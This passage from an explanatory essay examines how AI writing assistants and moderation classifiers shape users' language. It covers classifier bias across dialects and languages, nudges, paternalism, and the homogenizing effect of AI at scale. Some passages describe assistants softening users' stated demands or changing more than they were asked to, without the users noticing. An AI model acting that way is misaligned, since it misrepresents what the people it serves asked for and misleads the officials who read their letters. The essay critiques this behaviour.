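| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

The rates on the union's forum would probably be different, because half the test texts were hateful and many of the acceptable ones mentioned groups that are often targets of hate. Several services were better at ranking hateful texts above acceptable ones than these rates suggest, so some errors came from the cut-off rather than the classifier.

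To find out which words raised the services' scores, the researchers replaced words for minority groups with words for majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, enough to move a sentence from 0.5 past a cut-off of 0.7. Terms for Asian and Latino people had little effect. In another collection of sentences, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

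The services also flagged people who were arguing against hate or using a slur for their own group. But when the researchers read a sample of the false positives, they judged 2% to 13% of them hateful after all, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) shows disagreement about the rule itself even more clearly. It uses 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against Facebook's published standards and then gave their own opinion, without knowing that Facebook had removed it.

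At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33%. They were more evenly split on the rest. In 71% of the personal judgments, the annotator would have kept the post up. Annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hatred of Jews, but not about posts supporting Palestinians or their armed groups.

These figures do not measure Facebook's error rate, because the researchers recruited people through one author's Facebook account during a campaign against the company, and participants chose which posts to send. Facebook bans praise for groups it considers terrorist, and 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups, including Hamas, or their leaders. An annotator who sees such a group as legitimate may accept the ban but disagree with Facebook about which groups are terrorist, and a more accurate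 classifier would not settle that disagreement.

A classifier can also look fair because it misses most of the abuse in a language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply condemning a slur, and hateful sentences without slurs or swear words. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed. The table leaves out the smallest of three guard models, which are language models that screen text for safety.

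| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (guard model) | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard (guard model) | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list and both guard models produced the fewest false positives in Hindi, but all three missed more hate in Hindi than in English. A tester who reported only false positives would wrongly conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. Qwen3Guard's larger version was much better than the smallest model at telling hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

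The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. However, the sentences were artificial, and the guard models are mainly meant to screen requests to chatbots. All three authors have roles at a company that develops a rival approach, which detects harmful behaviour rather than harmful words. The study didn't test that approach.

Neither test gives a current false-positive rate for African American English in ordinary posts. The union could measure one by collecting acceptable posts from members who speak different dialects, having speakers of each dialect confirm the labels, and comparing the share the classifier flags in each dialect. It would need enough posts to avoid mistaking chance for bias. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and a tester tries 100 cases from each, the measured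 rates of the best and worst groups will differ by about 9 points on average. With about 200 cases per group, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate was 10 points higher than the others'.

### What people do after moderation

A member whose post is removed may avoid the subject afterwards. Magdy and colleagues connect this to the "spiral of silence", a 1974 theory that people hide opinions they think will isolate them. They also cite a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. The audit of commercial services cites research in which wrongful removals led people who post about disability to censor themselves. Self-censorship is plausible, and some people report it, but none of this evidence shows how many posts people decided not to write.

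The union could get closer to an answer by comparing members whose posts scored just above the cut-off with those whose posts scored just below it. With a cut-off of 0.8, a post at 0.81 gets a flag and one at 0.79 doesn't, though the two are probably much alike. If the flagged members then post less than the others, or avoid the same subject more often, the flag is the likely cause.

The evidence that people leave is weaker still. Magdy and colleagues report that Facebook's rating in Google's app store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month during the 2021 campaign. This shows that many people were angry, but a person can give an app one star and keep using it. To measure departures, the union would have to compare how many flagged members and how many similar unflagged members were still posting several months later.

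The evidence that people change their vocabulary is more direct. Some Arab users altered how they wrote in 2021 to avoid automatic removal. In an experiment on Twitter, described below, 18 of 100 revised posts only disguised a swear word. Such substitutions are a form of language change. A substitute spreads within a group, outsiders learn what it means, developers retrain the classifier, and the group may move on to another word. A fall in the use of a banned word therefore doesn't show that people have become more polite. Groups that adopt different substitutes may also come to write less alike. It is less clear how common these substitutes are, or whether people keep using them where nobody moderates.

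Lax moderation can also silence people, because the targets of abuse may stop posting. Violent threats against members of the US Congress quadrupled after Meta loosened its rules, but that comparison didn't measure whether anyone stopped posting. An experiment by Matias, summarised in *The Language of Approval* (2025), gives better evidence that enforcing norms can increase participation. When a Reddit science forum displayed its rules at the top of discussions, newcomers' participation rose by about 70%, and first-time commenters' compliance rose by 8 percentage points. The experiment changed how visible the rules were, so it doesn't show that removing more posts would have the same effect.

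Total activity is a poor measure of who gets to speak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Abuse can therefore keep some readers interested while it drives its targets away. The union should count how many different members post, and which groups they belong to, instead of counting posts.

### Asking people to reconsider

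A platform can also ask people to think again before they post. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe a six-week experiment on 219,052 Twitter users who were about to send a reply that a classifier scored as offensive. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a prompt that let them edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. In a check before the experiment, most annotators judged 95% of a sample of such replies to be toxic.

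People withdrew 9% of the prompted replies, revised 22% and sent 69% unchanged. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals: 37 were less offensive, 60 were about as offensive, and 3 were more offensive. About 17% of prompts therefore led people to withdraw a reply or make it less offensive. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in their total number of replies.

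The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. By the end of the experiment, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group had written five replies that qualified for a prompt. Judging from the study's totals, this change in habits probably accounted for roughly a quarter of the fall in offensive replies, and withdrawn and revised replies for most of the rest.

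This looks like spillover, but the prompts stayed on throughout the experiment. People may have written more carefully because they expected another prompt, and might have gone back to their old habits once the prompts stopped. A follow-up after that point would separate the two explanations. The effect also weakened with repetition, as people withdrew 11% of replies the first time they saw a prompt and a smaller share each time after that.

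Because the total didn't change, the prompts probably didn't stop many users from replying. However, the average could have stayed the same if a small group stopped replying while others wrote a little more. The accuracy check also couldn't rule out dialect bias, because annotators who misread a dialect would agree with a classifier that misread it in the same way. All three researchers worked for Twitter, which funded the study.

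Timing may matter. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, 2024) tested seven messages shown to people as they entered a mock newsfeed, including appeals to empathy and to social norms. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. A general appeal on arrival is easier to ignore than a question about a sentence someone has just written, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in what they measured. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), changes to a social media site's design made people's posts slightly less toxic but had no significant effect on their comments.

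Prompts can enforce a style as well as discourage abuse. Wikipedia articles are supposed to have a neutral tone, and many newcomers find this hard. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found promotional wording in 56% of newer volunteers' additions to English Wikipedia. Other editors reversed 22% of those additions, compared with about 15% of the rest. In September 2025 the foundation began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. The feature asks newcomers to reconsider promotional wording before they publish. The foundation later planned to turn it on by default for newcomers to those sites.

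That test's design, set out in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, would also suit the union. The foundation decided in advance to pause the rollout if the share of people who finished their edits fell by 20% or more. It also planned to ask people why they dismissed a prompt, and to use the share who called it irrelevant as a measure of false positives.

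Prompts may work better when they ask for something specific, and adding a source is a clearer task than changing one's tone. In another Wikipedia experiment, described in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, people prompted to add a source were 2.2 times as likely to publish an addition that had one and that nobody reversed within 48 hours. Reddit has also run a large randomized test of prompts based on rules that communities write themselves, described in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024).

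A neutral tone suits an encyclopedia better than a forum where people complain about having no heat. Gina Masullo, who wrote a book on online incivility, told Undark that people don't always speak perfectly when they discuss politics with passion (*Researchers ask does enforcing civility stifle online debate*, 2022). The union should therefore test a prompt about threats separately from one about rudeness. If it combined them, a fall in threats could hide that members had also stopped sounding angry.

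### One classifier for many websites

For almost a decade, many websites and researchers relied on Perspective to define toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, after a surge in online abuse. The same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and platforms increasingly turned to automated moderation. Perspective was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

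A shared classifier makes the same mistakes on every site that uses it. Suppose three websites use separate classifiers that each wrongly reject 2% of acceptable posts. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same acceptable post is 8 in a million. If all three use the same classifier and cut-off, the chance is 2%, and someone who writes in a dialect the classifier often misclassifies can't avoid the problem by switching to another of the three sites.

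Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions for labelling its training data were looser, since a comment could count as toxic for rudeness alone. The classifier's score also didn't depend on who was speaking to whom, so "I'll kill him" would get the same score in a joke between friends as in a threat.

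Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A forum that kept the same cut-off would have changed its rule without knowing it. The union can detect such changes by scoring the same few hundred posts every month and comparing the results.

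Perspective may also have influenced writing assistants. Google and DeepMind used it to filter toxic text from language models' training data. Because it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, the filter removed too much of that writing, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that this left models worse at understanding and producing it. Researchers then used Perspective to evaluate some of the same models, so those tests couldn't detect what the filter had removed. If Hartmann and colleagues are right, an error in moderation may have helped narrow assistants' default style. But developers also filter data in other ways, and nobody has measured how much of the narrowing came from Perspective.

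Perspective's faults are unusually well known, partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including some of the evidence that it is biased. Services that publish less about themselves could have worse faults.

Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, citing advances in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It is not offering direct help to users moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare its successors with it. A forum that uses Perspective should score a sample of its own posts before the service closes and have members label which ones are acceptable. It can't assume its old cut-off will still work, because a cut-off of 0.8 on a new classifier may ban different posts.

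## Deciding whether the pressure is justified

By this stage the tenants' union might know that its assistant makes complaints more formal, its forum ranks blunt posts higher, and its classifier removes some harmless posts. It would still have to decide whether any of this is wrong, because a norm that makes complaints more alike may also get more boilers repaired. The usual objection is that such pressure is paternalistic, which is a serious concern for some kinds of norm enforcement but doesn't apply to others.

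### Mill's case against custom

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may restrict a person's conduct only to protect other people. He thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry crowd outside a dealer's house. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle.

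Mill worried about custom even where no law enforced it. He accepted that custom deserves some deference as evidence of what other people have learned from experience. But he thought their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. A custom that suits most people may also not suit a particular person. And someone who follows even a good and suitable custom only because others do learns nothing from it, since people exercise their judgment "only in making a choice".

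An assistant's default style is like a custom, because it comes from what many people have written and what raters liked. A formal letter may work on a large housing company and fail on a landlord who lives downstairs. Mill's point about judgment applies even if the assistant's advice is always right. A tenant who has accepted fifty letters polished by an assistant may still not know what makes a letter work. A better model wouldn't remove that objection and might strengthen it, because tenants would have less reason to think about their letters.

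Mill also noticed that people can conform and still keep changing, "provided all change together", as they do with clothes. The word "delve" went in and out of fashion in much this way. Mill's argument about judgment doesn't depend on his historical evidence, which is far weaker. He credited Europe's progress to its variety and claimed that custom had left the whole of "the East" without a history, which is prejudice.

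### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives Dworkin's definition. One party acts paternalistically toward another by doing something if three conditions hold:

1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

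Deleting "clown" from a tenant's draft may not meet these conditions. The tenant asked for an improvement, though perhaps not for that one, and can reject the edit. On Dworkin's account, a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a suggestion in a sidebar seems similar. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with how someone makes a decision. That would more easily cover predictive text, which can supply a sentence before the writer has thought of one.

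A company that softens users' writing to protect its own reputation doesn't meet the condition about motive. Calling it paternalistic would wrongly credit it with acting for the users' good. Most companies probably have mixed motives, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that requiring paternalists to act only for the other person's good may be too strict.

Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is acceptable. Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, which permits interference when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, for example because they lack information. Once they know the facts and choose freely, others must respect the choice. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, then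 let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. (Writers on public policy also use "soft paternalism" for any paternalism that avoids force, which is a different idea.)

If a tenant's post includes the word "clown", an assistant can warn that a judge may read the post and still keep the word if the tenant wants it. This is soft paternalism at most. Deleting the word each time the tenant restores it would be hard paternalism.

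The justification also depends on whether the assistant is interfering with a person's means or their ends. Removing the insult serves the tenant's own goal if the tenant wants the heating repaired and the insult will delay the repair. But if the tenant wants the neighbours to know what the landlord is like, removing it replaces that goal with another. The assistant often can't tell which it is doing, because the tenant has only asked it to "improve this".

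### Protecting other people, and influence nobody intended

Removing the post "I'll kill him" protects the landlord, so the paternalism objection doesn't apply. The union has to show instead that the post could cause harm, that removing it helps, and that the classifier doesn't also remove too many innocent posts.

Some rules that appear to protect people from others are paternalistic. Suppose the forum hides photographs of mouldy bedrooms because readers might find them upsetting, even from readers who chose to open a thread about mould. The rule restricts the person posting to protect readers from their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism and compares it to banning the manufacture of cigarettes for the sake of people who want to smoke.

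Other pressure is unintended. Probably nobody at three rival companies decided to strip contractions from people's life stories. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who think intention matters even when the effect is the same, because deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another. On that view, an accidental style is less of an insult to the writer. But it can still do as much damage. A letter that gives the wrong repair deadline misleads the tenant whether or not anyone meant it to.

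Pressure that began as an accident becomes a decision once the developer knows about it and leaves it in place. If a developer measures the loss of contractions and doesn't fix it, its reason matters. It may believe formal writing is better for users, which could be paternalistic, or it may not want to pay for a fix, which is neglect. Stuart Mills argues in *The autonomous choice architect* (2022) that the humans who program such systems remain responsible for the systems' influence.

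### The defence of nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of steering people without forcing them. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who learns that the order of the food affects what people choose. She can arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as fat as possible. Every arrangement influences people, and few would defend the second or third option. Thaler and Sunstein call the first option libertarian paternalism, because it aims at people's good but leaves every dish available. They later called this kind of steering a nudge.

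Defaults are the clearest case. When one employer enrolled staff in a retirement plan automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Non-enrolment had also been a default, but few people noticed because it seemed so natural. Leaving a draft alone is likewise a default for a writing assistant. Feeds also set defaults. Mills cites a 2015 account of Facebook's feed, which each day picked about 300 of some 1,500 posts for the average user.

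Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to pick a default when nobody can directly measure what is best for people. The designer can use what most people would choose if asked, make everyone choose, or use the default that the fewest people reject. The last seems to favour polishing, because few writers undo it. But Thaler and Sunstein also think defaults stick largely through inertia, so a low rejection rate may not mean people are satisfied.

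Their evidence avoids this problem because it covers both defaults. Few employees left the plan when enrollment was automatic, and many joined when it wasn't. The union could run the same comparison by giving half its members an assistant that polishes by default and the other half one that only corrects mistakes. If 40% of those with the correcting assistant turned polishing on and 5% of those with the polishing assistant turned it off, members would seem to want polishing. If hardly anyone in either group changed the setting, the test would mostly have measured inertia.

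Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, compares a good nudge to a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has picked and imposes no penalty for ignoring it. He accepts that a nudge threatens autonomy if its designers disregard people's own goals or make refusal hard. The comparison suits a spelling correction, because the tenant was trying to spell the word properly, but not an edit that turns a demand for a rent cut into a request for dialogue, because that changes what the tenant is asking for.

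Most people seem to accept nudges in general. Sunstein reports a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues, in which most respondents in both countries approved of six out of eight examples, including a cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level. Fewer than half of the Americans supported the other two, automatic registration as an organ donor and an automatic carbon charge on flights. Sunstein thinks people object when a designer uses their inertia to settle something expensive or morally sensitive. A person's stated opinion is morally sensitive, so this finding gives some reason to expect that people would object to a default that softens it, although Hagman and colleagues did not ask about that case.

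### Replies to the defence

Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, which is the range of options a person has, from autonomy, which is control over how they evaluate those options. A nudge barely affects freedom, but it can reduce autonomy when it works by something other than reasons. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes. They find this more alarming than a seat-belt law, even though the law carries penalties, because a driver who obeys the law at least knows that someone is making her do it, and the viewers don't.

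They are more relaxed where something would have swayed people anyway, as with the food in the cafeteria. This is often true of tone, since a tenant with no assistant might copy the tone of a neighbour's letter without thinking.

Disclosure may not change behaviour much, though it should help if the problem is that the influence is hidden. In a study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defaults had as much effect after researchers told people they had set the default because defaults usually work. Writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues also kept their AI paragraphs after warnings about unwelcome side effects. Because these people knew about the influence, it is harder to argue that it bypassed their judgment, but they may not have wanted the trouble of resisting it.

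The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in The New York Review of Books, objects to nudges on grounds of dignity. A nudge uses a person's bad habits to get a good result but leaves the habits unchanged, and he would rather become a better chooser. This objection applies to an assistant that silently rewrites a confusing paragraph, and much less to one that explains what confused the reader.

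Glen Whitman, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, asks whose preferences a nudge serves. People often want one thing when calm and another when angry, and he sees no scientific basis for treating the calm preference as the real one. An assistant that tones down an angry post makes that assumption. A month later, the tenant may regret writing "clown", but may also think the polite version was cowardly. Whitman also expects gentle interventions to lead to forceful ones, because each new default makes the next step look moderate. He is warning about governments, and this escalation is only a risk, but a company could also move from suggesting a word to inserting it and then to refusing the alternative.

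Thaler replies that he and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and jokes that they could never agree on what to impose. This standard doesn't settle which judgment counts when a person's own judgments conflict. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase, and that their case would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one.

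### AI that advises each person differently

Sunstein has since applied the idea to AI. In papers including *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and *Liberal AI* (2026), he proposes "choice engines" that would learn what a person cares about and recommend options accordingly. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes one that recommends a fuel-efficient petrol car to a buyer with no interest in an electric one. The engine corrects for missing information and biases that harm people later, but the buyer can ignore it. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit people's biases.

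Personalisation would answer part of the complaint about homogenisation. If a system took into account that one tenant wanted an apology and another wanted money, it would help them write different letters. Calboli and Engelen think personalisation could also make nudges more respectful of people's goals, although they doubt that public bodies can simply copy what has worked for businesses. But it requires a system that adapts to its users, and the Claude models that Pourdavood tested gave nearly the same advice whichever country the user mentioned.

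Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, replies that the right to opt out doesn't protect people's ability to judge for themselves. Delegating one choice is trivial, but after ten years of doing so, he argues, a person may still be free to reject the engine's advice but no longer have the judgment to do it well. The engine also has to decide what counts as a bias and what as a preference, so it partly defines the "real" wishes it is supposed to serve. As people adopt its recommendations, their wishes and its model of them converge, so its success rate rises even if it never understood them.

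McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on later exams without it. This is evidence that people can lose practice at a skill, but not that they lose the ability to decide what they want, and his ten-year forecast goes well beyond it. The skill and the ability to decide may be more closely linked in writing than in buying a car, because people often find out what they think by trying to put it into words.

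In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein argues that firm rules have the best case when most people are making a mistake, and that leaving people alone makes sense when they differ from one another, are well informed and aren't subject to bias. Nudges often do better than firm rules when people differ. This suggests that an AI system has a stronger case for correcting "recieve", which is almost always a mistake, than for softening blunt writing, because people write bluntly for different reasons and many know exactly how they sound.

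### When one adviser has a billion clients

According to the argument from scale, a preference that is harmless in a human editor can matter in an AI assistant. An assistant that prefers "proprietor" to "landlord" could change which word a whole country uses, even if it presses each writer no harder than an editor with the same preference would.

The number of people can't be the whole explanation, because a million editors between them also reach a great many writers. The difference is that the editors' preferences partly cancel out. Suppose there are $K$ equally popular advisers. Each shifts its clients' formality up or down by its own amount, and these amounts have an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. If the correlation between any two advisers' shifts is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the shift in the whole population's average is

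$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

| Advisers | Correlation | Typical shift in the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| A million independent editors | 0 | 0.001$s$ |
| One AI system | n/a | $s$ |
| Five independent AI systems | 0 | 0.45$s$ |
| Five AI systems with similar habits | 0.8 | 0.92$s$ |

The first row overstates how varied human advice is, since editors share fashions and schooling. In the last two rows, competition among five systems more than halves the shift if their habits are unrelated, but hardly reduces it if they are similar. The evidence from Parikh and from Wenger and Kenett suggests that the real market is closer to the last row, though nobody has measured $\rho$ for formality. Competition would protect variety better if companies competed on style, but so far they seem to compete mainly on how good each answer is.

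Users can also ignore advice. If they follow a fraction $a$ of it, the shift shrinks to $a$ times its size. The effect would be negligible if people rejected nearly everything, but the writers in Padmakumar and He's study accepted about 70% of suggestions. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that people often take a continuation that seems good enough instead of writing their own. The freedom to refuse therefore protects someone who cares strongly about a word much better than it protects average usage among people who don't. Refusal works best when people notice the pressure, as they eventually did with "delve".

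The number of nudges in one person's life can matter too. Waldron finds most nudges sensible one at a time but doesn't want to live in "nudge-world", where someone has arranged nearly every choice. *Power to Nudge* objects on political grounds that a government with wide powers to nudge holds power over citizens that they can't properly control. A company's users can leave more easily than a country's citizens can, but they can't vote out its managers.

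Wide influence is not wrong in itself. Dictionaries reach everyone too, and a correct warning that a rent strike can lead to eviction does more good the more tenants see it. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models differ in kind from schools and books, which teach methods that people must absorb and adapt, because a model produces the finished text. That seems true when a model drafts a letter, but not when it only explains the law. A norm's effects, good or bad, grow with the number of people it reaches, so a norm that reaches a billion people needs a better justification than the same norm applied by one editor.

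### Variety as a shared good

The loss of variety may harm people who never used the system. Sourati and colleagues argue that groups solve problems better when their members reason differently. They cite children from the Menominee, a Native American people, who often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. A team with both habits could notice things that a team with only one would miss. They also warn that decisions can get worse when everyone relies on the same method, even if it is the best one available.

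They cite work by Hong and Page for the claim that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. The title of Hong and Page's paper says only that such groups *can*. The benefit also comes from variety in how people think, while much of the evidence on AI concerns variety in how they write. Burtch's programmers converged in their text without clearly converging in their approach, so less varied writing doesn't prove less varied thinking.

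Some variety in style is useful even if everyone thinks alike. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may drop small words, repeat themselves and misspell more often, and an AI that polished their emails would hide those signs from a doctor or relative. A housing inspector might also learn something from an incoherent letter sent by a normally careful tenant.

If variety is a shared good, individual consent can't guarantee a good result. Suppose polishing a letter is worth 5 points to the member who does it, but makes all the union's letters easier to ignore, which takes 0.1 points from each of the 100 members. Each member gains 4.9 points by polishing, whatever the others do. If all 100 polish, each gains 5 points and loses 10. Economists call such harms to other people externalities, and Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, suggests that choice engines could take them into account.

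Making a tenant write letters without AI help, in order to protect variety, would restrict one person for the benefit of others. Under Mill's harm principle, that would be justified only if it prevented harm to others, and slightly duller letters are hardly the sort of harm he had in mind. But an AI company can stop pushing its users toward the same style and norms without restricting anyone.

### The case for writing alike

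Shared standards make text easier to use. If every complaint gives the address, the fault and the date in the same order, an inspector can compare 300 of them in an afternoon. Sourati and colleagues, who are mostly worried about homogenization, accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder. They add that a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects, and that hiding personal traits in text can protect people from surveillance or discrimination. They also noted in an earlier version of their paper that AI help can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, especially in formal or high-stakes settings.

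Weaker writers have the most to gain. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, nearly all the improvement went to people who scored low on a creativity test, and AI-assisted writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues were far more likely to pass for native speakers. A tenant writing in a second language may care much more about being taken seriously than about keeping a personal style. Someone who tells that tenant to preserve an authentic voice is asking them to give up a benefit so that other people can have more variety.

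Many people also choose convergence freely. Sunstein, in *Choosing not to choose*, points out that people often prefer to delegate a decision, and that making them decide can itself be paternalistic. Mill's argument about judgment is a good reason to offer a tenant practice at writing, but it would be paternalistic for the union to withdraw the assistant so that members would develop their faculties.

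A free choice can still be a response to unfair pressure. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants prompted users to soften their accents. Someone who does this to be understood has chosen to, but only because the assistant understands other accents better. Similarly, an applicant might remove dialect from a letter because employers dislike it. The edit helps that applicant but doesn't reduce the prejudice, and it may make things worse for applicants who don't edit, if employers come to expect standard English from everyone.

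Much of the conflict disappears if the union treats the parts of a complaint separately. Members lose little when their complaints share a layout, a legal deadline and standard spelling, but they lose more if the assistant also standardises how they describe what happened, how angry they sound and what they want done.

### Five questions, in order

The union can put these considerations into questions and ask them about one specific norm at a time.

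1. **Who benefits?** If the norm protects other people, the writer's consent isn't essential, but the union needs evidence of the harm. If it benefits only the writer, everything depends on the next two answers. If it benefits only the company, or nobody, there is little to justify it.
2. **Who consented, and to what?** Asking for a correction isn't consent to a change of opinion.
3. **How easy is refusal?** The writer has to notice the change, understand it and be able to undo it without much effort.
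4. **Who bears the errors?** A norm is harder to defend when one group benefits and another pays for the mistakes.
5. **What is lost in aggregate?** A norm can pass every other test for each writer and still do damage when a million people follow it.

A member asks for a grammar check, and the assistant changes "the radiators was cold" to "the radiators were cold". The member asked for the change, benefits from it, and can see and reverse it. The member also bears the harm from errors, which arise mainly when the tool treats dialect as a mistake, so someone quoting a neighbour should be able to keep the neighbour's words. Little is lost across all users, since standard spelling and agreement are useful partly because people share them. The pressure is justified as long as the assistant corrects only grammar. In tests by Abdulhai and colleagues, models given the same instruction often changed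 more than that.

A writing tool might suggest replacing "landlord" with "property owner", as Google Docs once did. It's hard to say who benefits, since few readers object to "landlord". If the prompts are on by default, the writer hasn't consented to them, but ignoring one takes a second. Ignoring them gets harder if the prompt returns every time the writer uses the word.

People are poor judges of such prompts when they agree with the politics. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on the left and right both tended to support a nudge when it was illustrated with an example that suited their side, and to oppose the same nudge when the example didn't. A member who likes "property owner" could therefore ask whether they would accept a prompt to write "slumlord". The aggregate effect matters more for contested words than for grammar,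 because one company would be choosing the word for everyone. An optional prompt that gives its reason and accepts a refusal is justified, but a repeated prompt for "landlord" that is on by default is not.

**A softened opinion.** A member writes, "The council must cap rents this year," and asks for a clearer version. The assistant returns, "The council may wish to consider a range of approaches to rising rents." The member asked only for clarity and gains nothing from the softening, unless they wanted to sound less committed, while the company may avoid some controversy. The member can reject the new version but probably won't, because it reads smoothly and they may not notice that the demand is gone.

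The errors harm the member and also mislead the council about what tenants want. If 700 of 1,000 letters demand a cap and the assistant makes a third of those neutral, the council will count 467. This is the most serious aggregate loss in any of these cases. The rise in neutral essays among heavy users of AI does not prove that AI is the cause, but it is a reason to check for this loss. Softening an opinion fails on every question unless the member asked for it. The assistant could still mention that a milder letter might persuade more councillors, and let the member decide.

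**A removed post.** The forum deletes the tenant's post because it ends, "I swear I'll kill him." The deletion doesn't need the tenant's consent because it protects the landlord and perhaps other readers. But the forum deliberately gives the tenant no way to refuse, so the tenant needs some other protection, such as an explanation and an appeal to a human moderator. The classifier's errors can harm the landlord, if it misses a real threat, or the tenant, if it removes a figure of speech. Wrongful removals may fall mostly on speakers of one dialect, and the forum would then also lose that group's complaints.

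Mill's corn dealer example helps here because Mill judged the same words differently depending on where someone said them. A sentence that gives the landlord's address and a time is close to the speech outside the dealer's house. The tenant's post is closer to an outburst at the end of a bad week, and the forum could hold it for review or ask the tenant to remove the last sentence. If the forum deletes the post only because of the word "clown", it isn't protecting the landlord from violence, and it would need evidence that such insults drive other people away.

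## Redesigning writing assistants

Suppose the tenants' union decides that its assistant may correct grammar and refuse to write threats, but must stop softening members' demands and making their complaints sound alike. The union could retrain the model, change how the assistant draws answers from it, redesign the screen, or have the assistant learn about each member. Researchers have tried all four approaches, and several designs made text more varied in tests. But extra variety can make the text worse, and it doesn't always make one user's writing differ from another's.

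### Rewarding uncommon good answers

In ordinary preference tuning, a developer often samples several answers to a request, scores them with a reward model, and trains the model to favour the best answer over the worst. This does not reinforce answers that are nearly as good as the best. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to favour the least common of the answers that score close to the highest over the most common of those that score close to the lowest.

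Suppose a model writes these five openings for a complaint. "Close" means within a quarter of the range of scores, so 8 or above is high and 4 or below is low.

| Opening | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I am writing to express my concern" | 10 | 0.40 |
| "We've had no heat for three weeks" | 9 | 0.10 |
| "My kid's been coughing since the boiler died" | 8 | 0.03 |
| "It has come to my attention that" | 4 | 0.30 |
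| "Heat heat heat" | 2 | 0.01 |

Ordinary tuning would teach the model to favour "I am writing to express my concern" over "Heat heat heat", which it rarely writes anyway. The new method would instead teach it to favour mentioning the coughing child over writing "It has come to my attention that".

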